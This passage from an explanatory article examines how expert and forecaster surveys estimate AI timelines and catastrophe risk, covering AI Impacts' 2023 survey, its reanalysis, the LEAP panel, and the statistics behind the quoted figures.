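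AI Impacts then fits a gamma curve, F(t), to each respondent's answers. The curve gives the probability that HLMI exists t years from now. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A computer adjusts the curve's shape and scale to minimize the sum of the squared differences between these three probabilities and the curve's values at 5, 20 and 50 years. With two numbers to adjust and three points to match, the curve usually misses at least one point slightly.

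The last step is to average the curves of all n respondents for each future year:

average(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The year in which this average reaches 50% differs from both the median and the mean of the dates respondents gave, as an invented example with three people shows.

| | Wait for an even chance | Probability within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 10 years | 90% |
| Moderate | 25 years | 50% |
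| Sceptic | 200 years | 5% |
| Mean | 78 years | 48% |
| Median | 25 years | 50% |

The averaged curve is at about 48% in year 25 and reaches 50% soon afterwards, close to the median answer of 25 years. But the mean of the three waits is 78 years, which is far from all three answers. If the sceptic instead says 2,000 years, with no chance in the first 25, the mean wait rises to 678 years. The median doesn't change, and the averaged curve in year 25 drops only from 48% to 47%, because a probability can't fall below zero.

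In 2023, people asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) gave a mean answer of about 784,000 years, because some wrote "never" or something like it. Averaging probabilities avoids this distortion.

Averaging can let a sceptical minority largely determine the later dates on the curve, though, such as when it reaches 80%. For the average in the example to reach 80%, the three probabilities must add up to 240%. The optimist and the moderate can contribute at most 200% between them, so the sceptic has to reach 40%, which takes well over a century. By then the other two have been practically certain for decades.

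Averaging also ignores differences between small probabilities. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% and 10% in the first and 0.1% and 10% in the second. The averages are almost the same, 5.5% and 5.05%, although the lower forecast in the second pair is a tenth of that in the first. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 3.2% and 1.0%. This method fails on the AI Impacts data because so many respondents have curves at practically 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can pull the whole result to the same extreme.

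### Redoing the calculation

Adamczewski reran the 2023 analysis in 2024 to see which of these decisions matter. He published the code with the data, so anyone can try other combinations. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* is Ben Weinstein-Raun's short announcement of this work, though it is sometimes mistaken for a separate study.

The combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass exactly through all three points, or when he tried several other standard families. Yet some of the individual gamma curves fit very badly. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. He says he doesn't fully understand why the forecast changed so little, but most of the original fits were acceptable, and the bad ones were off at the 10% or 90% point rather than in the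 middle.

Taking the median of the curves in each year, instead of the mean, has a larger effect, but mostly on the early and late parts of the forecast. The median curve starts below the mean, because a few people who expect HLMI very soon no longer pull it up, and later rises above it, because the sceptics no longer hold it down. The two methods give similar years for a chance of around 50%.

The headline date depends on the question asked. Adamczewski regards HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers, giving each equal weight.

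| Answers and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116. Asking about jobs instead of tasks makes the 50% date more than 60 years later, and pooling the two puts it 26 years later than HLMI alone. The answer format moves the HLMI date by 17 years. The statistical choices barely affect it by comparison.

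Pooling stops people from picking whichever date suits them. Adamczewski also points out that AI Impacts already pools the two answer formats, so anyone who objects to mixing wordings on principle should publish four dates, not two. But giving the two questions equal weight is also a choice. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so weighting by respondents would give an earlier date than 2073. And if researchers understood "every task" and "every occupation" as different achievements, 2073 doesn't estimate when either will happen. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in pooling, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

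He also found that opinion on FAOL divides into two groups. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents have a probability close to zero and many others have one close to 100%, with fewer in between. HLMI answers are also spread out, but less clearly divided. The 50% date for FAOL therefore falls in the gap between the two groups.

### Quoting a single date

Most writers quote only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both, so readers of this literature are unlikely to learn that the same survey puts FAOL in the next century. Sarma and colleagues report both dates, but their estimate that framing can shift dates by 10 to 15 years within one definition is slightly lower than the 17-year difference between the answer formats.

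Adamczewski advises against giving only the 50% year. As a very short summary, he suggests saying that experts think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103. An even shorter version would say only that full automation is most likely to become feasible between those two years. Ideally, he would also report how much the experts disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. This is clearly better than "experts expect AGI by 2047". However, the 2048–2103 range still depends on his decision to pool answers, and it would be misleading to read it as a margin of error around a settled opinion.

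Most respondents may not have had a settled opinion. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI or something similar would arrive. Many of the others probably worked out a date on the spot, using whatever the question brought to mind, and a differently worded question would have brought other things to mind. In its FAQ on the survey's methods, AI Impacts lists this inconsistency first among the survey's limitations. Grace and colleagues also accept that if trivial changes in a question alter the answers this much, even the average answer to one version is a poor guide to the truth.

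A short, fair citation could say that in October 2023, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, while others in the same survey, asked about every job, gave 2116. The second year is less exact than it looks. About half of the people behind it got the fixed-years format, in which the last date was 2073, so their part of the forecast for 2116 comes entirely from extending fitted curves. The FAOL answers support nothing more precise than "after 2100".

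## What do standing panels of experts and forecasters say?

AI Impacts surveys a new list of researchers in each round, while the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score forecasts, pays the same few hundred people to answer questions about AI roughly once a month. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the panel put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40%.

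### Who is on the panel?

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wanted the kind of people policymakers would consult about AI. They drew up lists of such people in four fields.

| Field | Where the names came from | On the list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Most-cited authors of various ages, authors of top-rated conference papers | 719 | 61 | 8% |
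| Economics | Leading economists, most-cited authors on AI and technology | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| Industry | Contributors to leading models, staff of well-funded AI companies | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Policy | Research staff at institutions prominent in AI policy | 881 | 96 | 11% |

Overall, about 7% of the people on these lists took part. Invitees also recommended another 172 people, which probably explains most of the difference between the 280 participants in the table and the full panel of 339. Policy staff are the largest group on the full panel, with 119 members, but Murphy and colleagues weight the four fields equally in the results.

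The panel also has 60 superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Another 1,400 people represent the American public, though they are not a probability sample. The institute recruited mostly people who had worked hard on its earlier studies, then weighted their answers to match the US population.

Because so few experts took part, non-response could bias the results. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of the experts who answered had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, compared with 14% of those invited. They defined ties broadly, to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to over-represented groups and more to under-represented ones.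 This brought the effective altruism share to 12% and the lab share to 16%, and hardly changed the main results.

This is good evidence that neither imbalance explains the results, though the weighting can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as a dislike of putting numbers on the distant future.

### Prizes and written reasons

Each survey has five or six questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and superforecasters receive half that. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, while superforecasters spent 90 minutes. The institute supplies background figures with each question, such as the current value of the quantity panellists are forecasting.

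It also awards prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules that make honesty the best policy. A common rule penalises a forecaster by the square of the error. Suppose someone believes an event has a 70% chance and reports a probability p. The penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so the penalty they should expect is:

0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p²

Forecasters who believe an event has a 70% chance of happening can expect a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90%. No other report has a better expected score than 70%. Prizes based on this score should work well for a question about next December, but they can't have much influence on a forecast for 2050, since nobody will know the answer for decades.

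For many questions, panellists give a middle estimate, a low estimate with a 25% chance of being too high, and a high estimate with a 25% chance of being too low. This lets Murphy and colleagues separate each expert's uncertainty from the disagreement between experts. Across the first three waves, uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the total variation. One example of the disagreement is the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist with in 2030. The median expert's middle estimate was 18%, but a quarter of experts gave 9% or less and another quarter gave 30% or more.

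Experts also disagreed widely on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60% chance, while a quarter gave it less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. The experts' fields do not explain such differences, since computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff gave similar forecasts on most questions, even though economists are known as sceptics and lab employees as enthusiasts.

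Panellists also explain each forecast in writing, and they produced 1.7 million words in the first three waves. Human judges and language models award prizes for the best explanations, using secret criteria so that panellists can't tailor their writing to them. The explanations help readers interpret the forecasts. In Wave 10, for example, many panellists doubted that treatments discovered by AI would do much in the near term to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. They cited poverty and inadequate health systems, rather than doubts about AI's ability to find treatments.

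### What the panel said about AGI

The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
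- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the same article describes the threshold more loosely, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That would be harder to reach than the 90th percentile, which one professional in ten meets or exceeds. Anyone quoting the result should therefore use the full definition.

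Panellists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that such a system exists. The median expert's answer was 80%. Panellists then assumed this would happen and estimated when. The median answers were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%.

All three years therefore apply only if AGI arrives this century. To get the overall chance by a given year, one has to multiply by the 80% chance that it arrives at all:

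chance by 2050 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057–58 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The forecast's 50% chance by 2050 and 75% chance by 2065 both assume that the panel will agree on AGI this century, which has an 80% chance. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). If the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, that happens in 2057 or 2058. Summarizing the forecast as "AGI by 2050" puts the date seven or eight years too early and omits the 20% chance that the panel will not agree on AGI this century.

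These overall figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers. The median probability and the median year may come from different people, so multiplying them may not give the overall chance that a typical panellist would accept. A hypothetical panel of three shows how large the error could be.

| Panellist | Chance before 2100 | Median year if it happens | Chance by 2050 if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
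|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2080 | 20% | 19% |
| B | 80% | 2035 | 70% | 56% |
| C | 30% | 2050 | 50% | 15% |

The medians in this example are 80% and 2050, as in LEAP, so the same multiplication gives 40%, but the median of the three overall chances is 19%. The real error is probably much smaller, since people who doubt that AGI will come this century presumably also tend to give late dates if it does. To remove the error, the institute would have to do the multiplication for each panellist before taking the median.

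Superforecasters gave the same 80% probability and a slightly earlier conditional year, 2047. In the first three waves, they had generally expected slightly less progress than the experts.

LEAP's date for an even chance of AGI, 2057–58, is about ten years later than the 2047 that researchers gave for HLMI in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The definitions alone would suggest an earlier date for LEAP, because its AGI does not have to do physical work, may fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and can cost several times as much as a person, while HLMI must do every task more cheaply than human workers. The surveys differ in too many other ways to tell which difference causes the gap. LEAP's experts include economists and policy staff, they spend longer on fewer questions, and they had to forecast when a majority would agree that AGI exists.

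### Expectations have risen a little

In Wave 8 the institute also repeated a first-wave question about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. Panellists divided 100% among the levels of a scale devised by the American forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Agriculture is at Level 9 and the rise of humans is at Level 10.

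| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

These averages cover only people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters, so a change in who replied can't explain the rise. But about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast over the nine months, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The change is clearer in the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and among superforecasters that answer replaced "technology of the decade" as the most common choice.

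In spring 2026, the experts still gave an average probability of 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10, or about a one-in-three chance in total that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did.

Superforecasters also expected faster progress on software tasks. The evaluation group METR measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and finds the longest ones that AI can complete at a given success rate. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public. All three groups expected the longest tasks AI could complete at that success rate to reach between 3 and 4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a result of just over 3 hours while the survey was still open. Todd scored a range of forecasts in October 2026 and found that superforecasters had underestimated recent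 progress more than AI experts had.

Among experts, 57.5% said AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. But about 68% of experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, almost the same share as among the public.

### The dispute over "rapid progress"

The most quoted result from LEAP's first wave came from a question about three scenarios for 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant but changes little. In the "rapid" one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The "moderate" scenario falls in between. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. They used the 23%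 figure to show that experts expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI labs.

The panellists had not given those probabilities. The institute had asked them what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. A blogger who writes as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, credits another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with spotting the problem and shows that the report had mixed up three questions:

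- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Someone can consistently give a different answer to each. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They also think the panel's most common choice has a 90% chance of being "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Their answer to the question about the most common choice should then be:

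0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

Suppose the expert, who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, is asked what share of the panel will choose "rapid", and expects 85% if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The average of these shares, weighted by their chances, is 35%, which is the best answer under the squared-error rule that LEAP used. Under a rule that penalised errors in proportion to their size, the best answer would be 20%, the share expected in the more likely case. So a belief of 23% can produce an answer of 36%, 35% or 20%, depending on the question and the scoring.

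The same arithmetic shows that we can learn little from the published 23% about how likely experts think rapid progress is. An expert who had these expectations of the panel and answered 23% to the question the institute actually asked would give rapid progress a chance of less than 5%. But an expert who misread the question and gave their own probability would mean 23%. At least one superforecaster has admitted to misreading it, and titotal suspects that many others did too, because the question ran to three and a half pages and did not repeat at the end what panellists had to estimate.

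The institute accepted that its wording was wrong and corrected both the report and its announcement of the panel. Both now say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Copies of the original are still online, so the old claim will probably keep circulating.

Murphy's co-author Ezra Karger defended the question itself. Karger argued that a direct forecast would be impossible to score because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Karger also argued that this error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts both points but still wants to know what the experts themselves believe, and proposes asking them directly, then adding questions about the panel that can be scored. This design seems better. It would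 make the survey slightly longer, but researchers could then tell experts who doubt rapid progress from those who doubt the panel's judgment.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress, including household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists who expected less had no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that these panellists could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some others thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This makes the results harder to interpret, since two people who choose "slow" might disagree even about what AI can do today.

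The AGI question in Wave 8 also depends on the panel's future opinion, but it is better designed, because it asks for a probability that most panellists will agree. A majority is also unlikely to remain wrong about AGI for decades, so the 80% is probably close to what the experts think about AGI itself. The years are less certain, because if panellists expect colleagues to take five years to recognise AGI, their dates will be five years later than when they expect it to arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project, so somebody would have to extend the panel or bring it back together to settle these questions.

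### Later waves and other expert surveys

As of Wave 10, LEAP's newest AGI forecasts were from spring 2026. Wave 9 covered major risks from AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Wave 10, conducted from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered possible benefits. The institute asked panellists to suppose that AI progress up to 2030 was slow or rapid and to forecast what would follow, so they did not have to predict their colleagues' votes.

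In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected life expectancy in the United States to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress was rapid and 85 if it was slow, compared with 79 now. With rapid progress, the median expert also expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, more than double the recent rate, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. This would be exceptionally fast by historical standards, but far below the runaway growth that some people expect from an intelligence explosion. The median forecasts of life satisfaction hardly differed between the scenarios.

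A separate study in 2025–26 asked 69 economists, as well as AI industry and policy professionals, superforecasters and the public, how AI progress would affect growth, productivity, inequality and the share of people in work. In LEAP's early waves, the median expert forecast that white-collar employment would grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, rather than the 6.8% implied by the recent trend, but Murphy and colleagues had not asked how much of the slowdown AI would cause.

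The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses from CFR's members and from a network of similar institutes abroad. The headline description of "350 experts" on AI's future could mislead readers about who responded. Of those who gave personal details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Only 39% considered themselves familiar or deeply familiar with technical developments in AI, compared with 73% for international relations.

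CFR's survey *AI and the Next Global Order* covers "frontier" AI, defined as whatever is most advanced at the time, and contains no forecast for AGI. Respondents could therefore agree about 2035 while imagining very different systems. More than 80% expected international rules on AI to be more fragmented than coherent by 2035, and only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with the technology.

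Asked how each of seven events would affect their estimates if it happened, over 70% of respondents thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent. CFR's summary says that these respondents consider an accident the most likely trigger for change, but the questionnaire did not ask that.

Respondents were divided on how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. On a scale from a few to dozens, 46% leaned towards a few and 54% towards dozens, with only 10% near the middle. CFR attributes this to a disagreement over whether leading models will remain expensive to build. Only 32% of respondents aged 65 or over leaned towards a few, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49 and 53% of those aged 50 to 64. Without the oldest group, about 57% would have leaned towards a few, reversing the majority.

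## How likely do researchers think a catastrophe is?

In AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, the median researcher put the chance of advanced AI causing human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* said that nearly all the headlines that followed in January 2024 reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, and argued that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. Earlier and later surveys have produced both lower and higher numbers, mostly because they asked about something slightly different.

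### Four versions of the question

Each respondent answered two questions about disaster. In the first, which had much the same format as Müller and Bostrom's, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The second, at the end of the survey, was chosen at random from three questions that mentioned extinction directly.

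| Question, in paraphrase | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| If HLMI exists, how likely is an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction? | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| How likely are AI advances to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| How likely is it that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause this? | 661 | 10% | 51% |
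| How likely are AI advances to cause this within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues describe the last three shares as people who gave "more than 10%" in one passage and "at least 10%" in their abstract. The abstract must be right, because otherwise the median for the control question would be above 10%.

The median answer to the control question is twice the median for the question before it. This looks inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a disaster and so can't be more likely than an AI disaster of any kind. But the share of respondents giving at least 10% was 47% for the earlier question and 51% for the control question, and a gap that small could be due to chance. Respondents tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other as soon as the share giving at least 10% passes half.

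This also makes the median a poor guide to change over time. The median for the "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the share of respondents giving that outcome at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. These estimates fell while researchers came to expect HLMI thirteen years sooner. The median for "extremely good" had dropped earlier, from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022.

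The title of AI Impacts' 2024 results calls advanced AI "unsafe", which gives no sign that concern had disappeared, but it doesn't show how likely researchers thought a catastrophe was.

### Why the mean is three times the median

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the general question about extinction or disempowerment. A few very high answers can produce a gap like this. Suppose eleven researchers answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 50% and 80%. The median is the sixth answer, 5%, but the mean is 16.2%. Without the two highest answers, the mean would fall to 5.3% and the median would still be 5%.

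A probability can't go below zero, so someone who thinks the danger is absurd can lower the mean only slightly, while someone who thinks disaster is likely can raise it much more. The median describes a typical researcher, and the mean suits a reader who considers every respondent equally likely to be right. Quoting only one of them hides the fact that some researchers see practically no risk and others think a disaster is more likely than not.

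Many respondents also took both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes seriously. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought the worst outcome was.

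Estimates depend much more on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed an audience at Harvard University using an adapted version of the same question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. The organisers had added a condition about AI development continuing "unimpeded", and respondents chose from bands instead of typing a number. The two surveys were also separated by more than two years of AI progress. But people who attend an event about existential risk from AI are probably more worried about it than most, and this may well explain more of the difference than the wording does.

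### Disasters that leave people alive

The three direct questions cover human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts chose the broader phrase to include any outcome that effectively ends humanity's control over its future, even if some or all people survive. A future in which everyone lives comfortably, but machines make every important decision and people can never take that power back, might well count.

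However, nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges this as one of the survey's main limitations and thinks the extinction share may be low. Some respondents mentioned other kinds of disaster in their written comments, and in conversation AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. The phrase "extremely bad" in the first question is even vaguer.

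Grace and colleagues note that the answers to all four questions were similar, which might mean that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined involved extinction or disempowerment. But a respondent with no detailed view might write 5% for almost any remote and terrible event. The means were also less similar than the medians. The "extremely bad" question had a mean of 9%, well below the 16.2% for the general question about extinction or disempowerment, even though it assumes HLMI exists and its wording seems to cover at least as much. A fair summary would therefore be "extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power".

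Other surveys have set the bar elsewhere:

- Zhang and colleagues used the five-outcome format in their 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%.
- A 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues describe, asked whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In all, 36% agreed. The question did not define "plausible", so one person might agree because of a 1% chance and another disagree despite a 5% chance.
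- The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel in 2026 about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the people alive within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. If AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median expert expects a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this kind by 2100, and a 15% chance of one from any cause.

The LEAP figure can't replace the 5%, because it includes disasters far short of extinction and applies only if progress is rapid. The institute also calculated how much of the total risk of catastrophe each panellist attributed to AI. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one.

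### What happened when experts and superforecasters argued

Respondents to most of these surveys answer once, without learning what anyone else thinks. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament instead gave participants months to debate. The participants were 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 people who study existential risk in general. Among many other questions, they forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

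Grace and colleagues give the median for each group. The intervals come from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the actual answers to see how much the median changes.

| Group | Median chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
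| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts' interval is very wide because there were few of them and they disagreed a great deal, and its lower end overlaps with the superforecasters' range. The tournament is therefore better evidence that superforecasters thought extinction unlikely than that AI experts as a profession put the probability at 3%.

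That 3% also fits reasonably well with AI Impacts' 5%. The tournament asked only about extinction by 2100, while AI Impacts' questions all include outcomes short of extinction and most have no deadline. Anyone who answers both consistently should give the tournament question the lower probability.

Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters, and later worked in teams that mixed the two groups. The institute offered money for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy. It had reason to expect some convergence, because the experts knew more about the technology and the superforecasters knew more about how often dramatic predictions fail. But few participants changed their minds much, and the two groups still disagreed about AI at the end.

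This failure is evidence against the idea that the two sides simply misunderstand each other and would agree after exchanging arguments, but it doesn't show which side is right. Superforecasters earned their records on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, and nobody can have a record of forecasting human extinction. The tournament's shorter-term questions can be used to check who forecast AI progress better, but someone could be right about the speed of progress and wrong about its consequences.

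### The main worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for probabilities at all, because they think such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are, and leave no room for other ideas of what the risks are. In June and July 2024 they surveyed 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, asking the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

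One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up a list of categories. The team refined the list, then sorted all 3,718 answers by hand, placing each in up to three categories. Only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control of AI | 4.0% |
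| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The result depends somewhat on how the team categorized the answers. It put one answer, which said AGI was approaching "but we are not ready in terms of safety", in a separate "safety" category (1.6%). It put others in "advanced AI" (2.0%) or "disempowerment" (1.0%), although AI Impacts' questions count severe disempowerment as a disaster on a par with extinction. Adding these three categories to existential risk and to alignment and control gives 12%. That is an upper limit, because some answers belong to more than one category and some people who wrote about alignment may have had modest failures in mind. The combined group would still be comparable in size to malicious use, the largest single category.

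Even without any regrouping, a 3.4% share naming existential risk is compatible with a median probability of 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues asked people to name one worry, while AI Impacts asked how likely a particular event was. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction this century but is almost certain that fake videos will disrupt the next election may well name misinformation. If every respondent had thought this way, nobody would have named existential risk, and the median probability would still have been 5%.

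In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79%). Researchers could rank these dangers first and still give a disaster for humanity a 5% chance. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the answers don't show whether respondents thought a scenario deserved concern because it would be terrible or because it was likely.

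Both surveys also found that most researchers are optimistic overall. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits equaled or outweighed its risks, while only 9% thought that the risks were greater.

O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", not as a potential superintelligence. This conclusion needs qualification, because 51% of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, so some of the 51% may have meant something modest. But researchers can expect a very powerful technology and still worry most about how people will use it.

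Answers to the open question show that extinction was not at the front of most researchers' minds in 2024. This matters for interpreting AI Impacts' 5% figure, since many people probably gave a number only because the survey asked for one. Among researchers who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. In the second group, 10% named hype, compared with 2% of the first.

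In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55% of the respondents who were asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Researchers can believe this and still give disaster a 5% chance without contradicting themselves. They might think, for example, that the public worries about robots with human hatreds when it should worry about AI with badly specified goals.

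### Does 5% really mean 5%?

People rarely need to distinguish a chance of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 100,000, and a survey that asks for a percentage does little to help them. A respondent who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely but doesn't want to rule it out might write a small whole number without meaning it literally. If many respondents did this, the 5% median would greatly exaggerate how worried researchers are.

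The main evidence for this is an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute reported with the tournament results. The institute first showed a group of respondents the odds of some rare events unrelated to AI, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and had them give their own estimates in the form "1 in X". Their answers for extinction were almost a million times lower than answers given in the usual percentage format. A change of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

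In its FAQ on the survey's methods, AI Impacts doubts that its respondents made such an error. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would probably choose 0% or 1%, and would have no reason to round up to 5%. AI Impacts agrees that many of the 0% and 1% answers might stand for chances far below 1%, but correcting them wouldn't affect the median, because they are already below it.

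The rest of the distribution is also hard to reconcile with the objection. Nearly half of respondents gave at least 10% on the general question, and some gave 50% or more. If the 5% answers were mistakes, then either these higher answers were mistakes too, or many researchers put the risk at 10% or more while hardly any put it at about 5%, which would be strange. AI Impacts adds that researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the others. If 5% were a mistake, more thought should have lowered their estimates.

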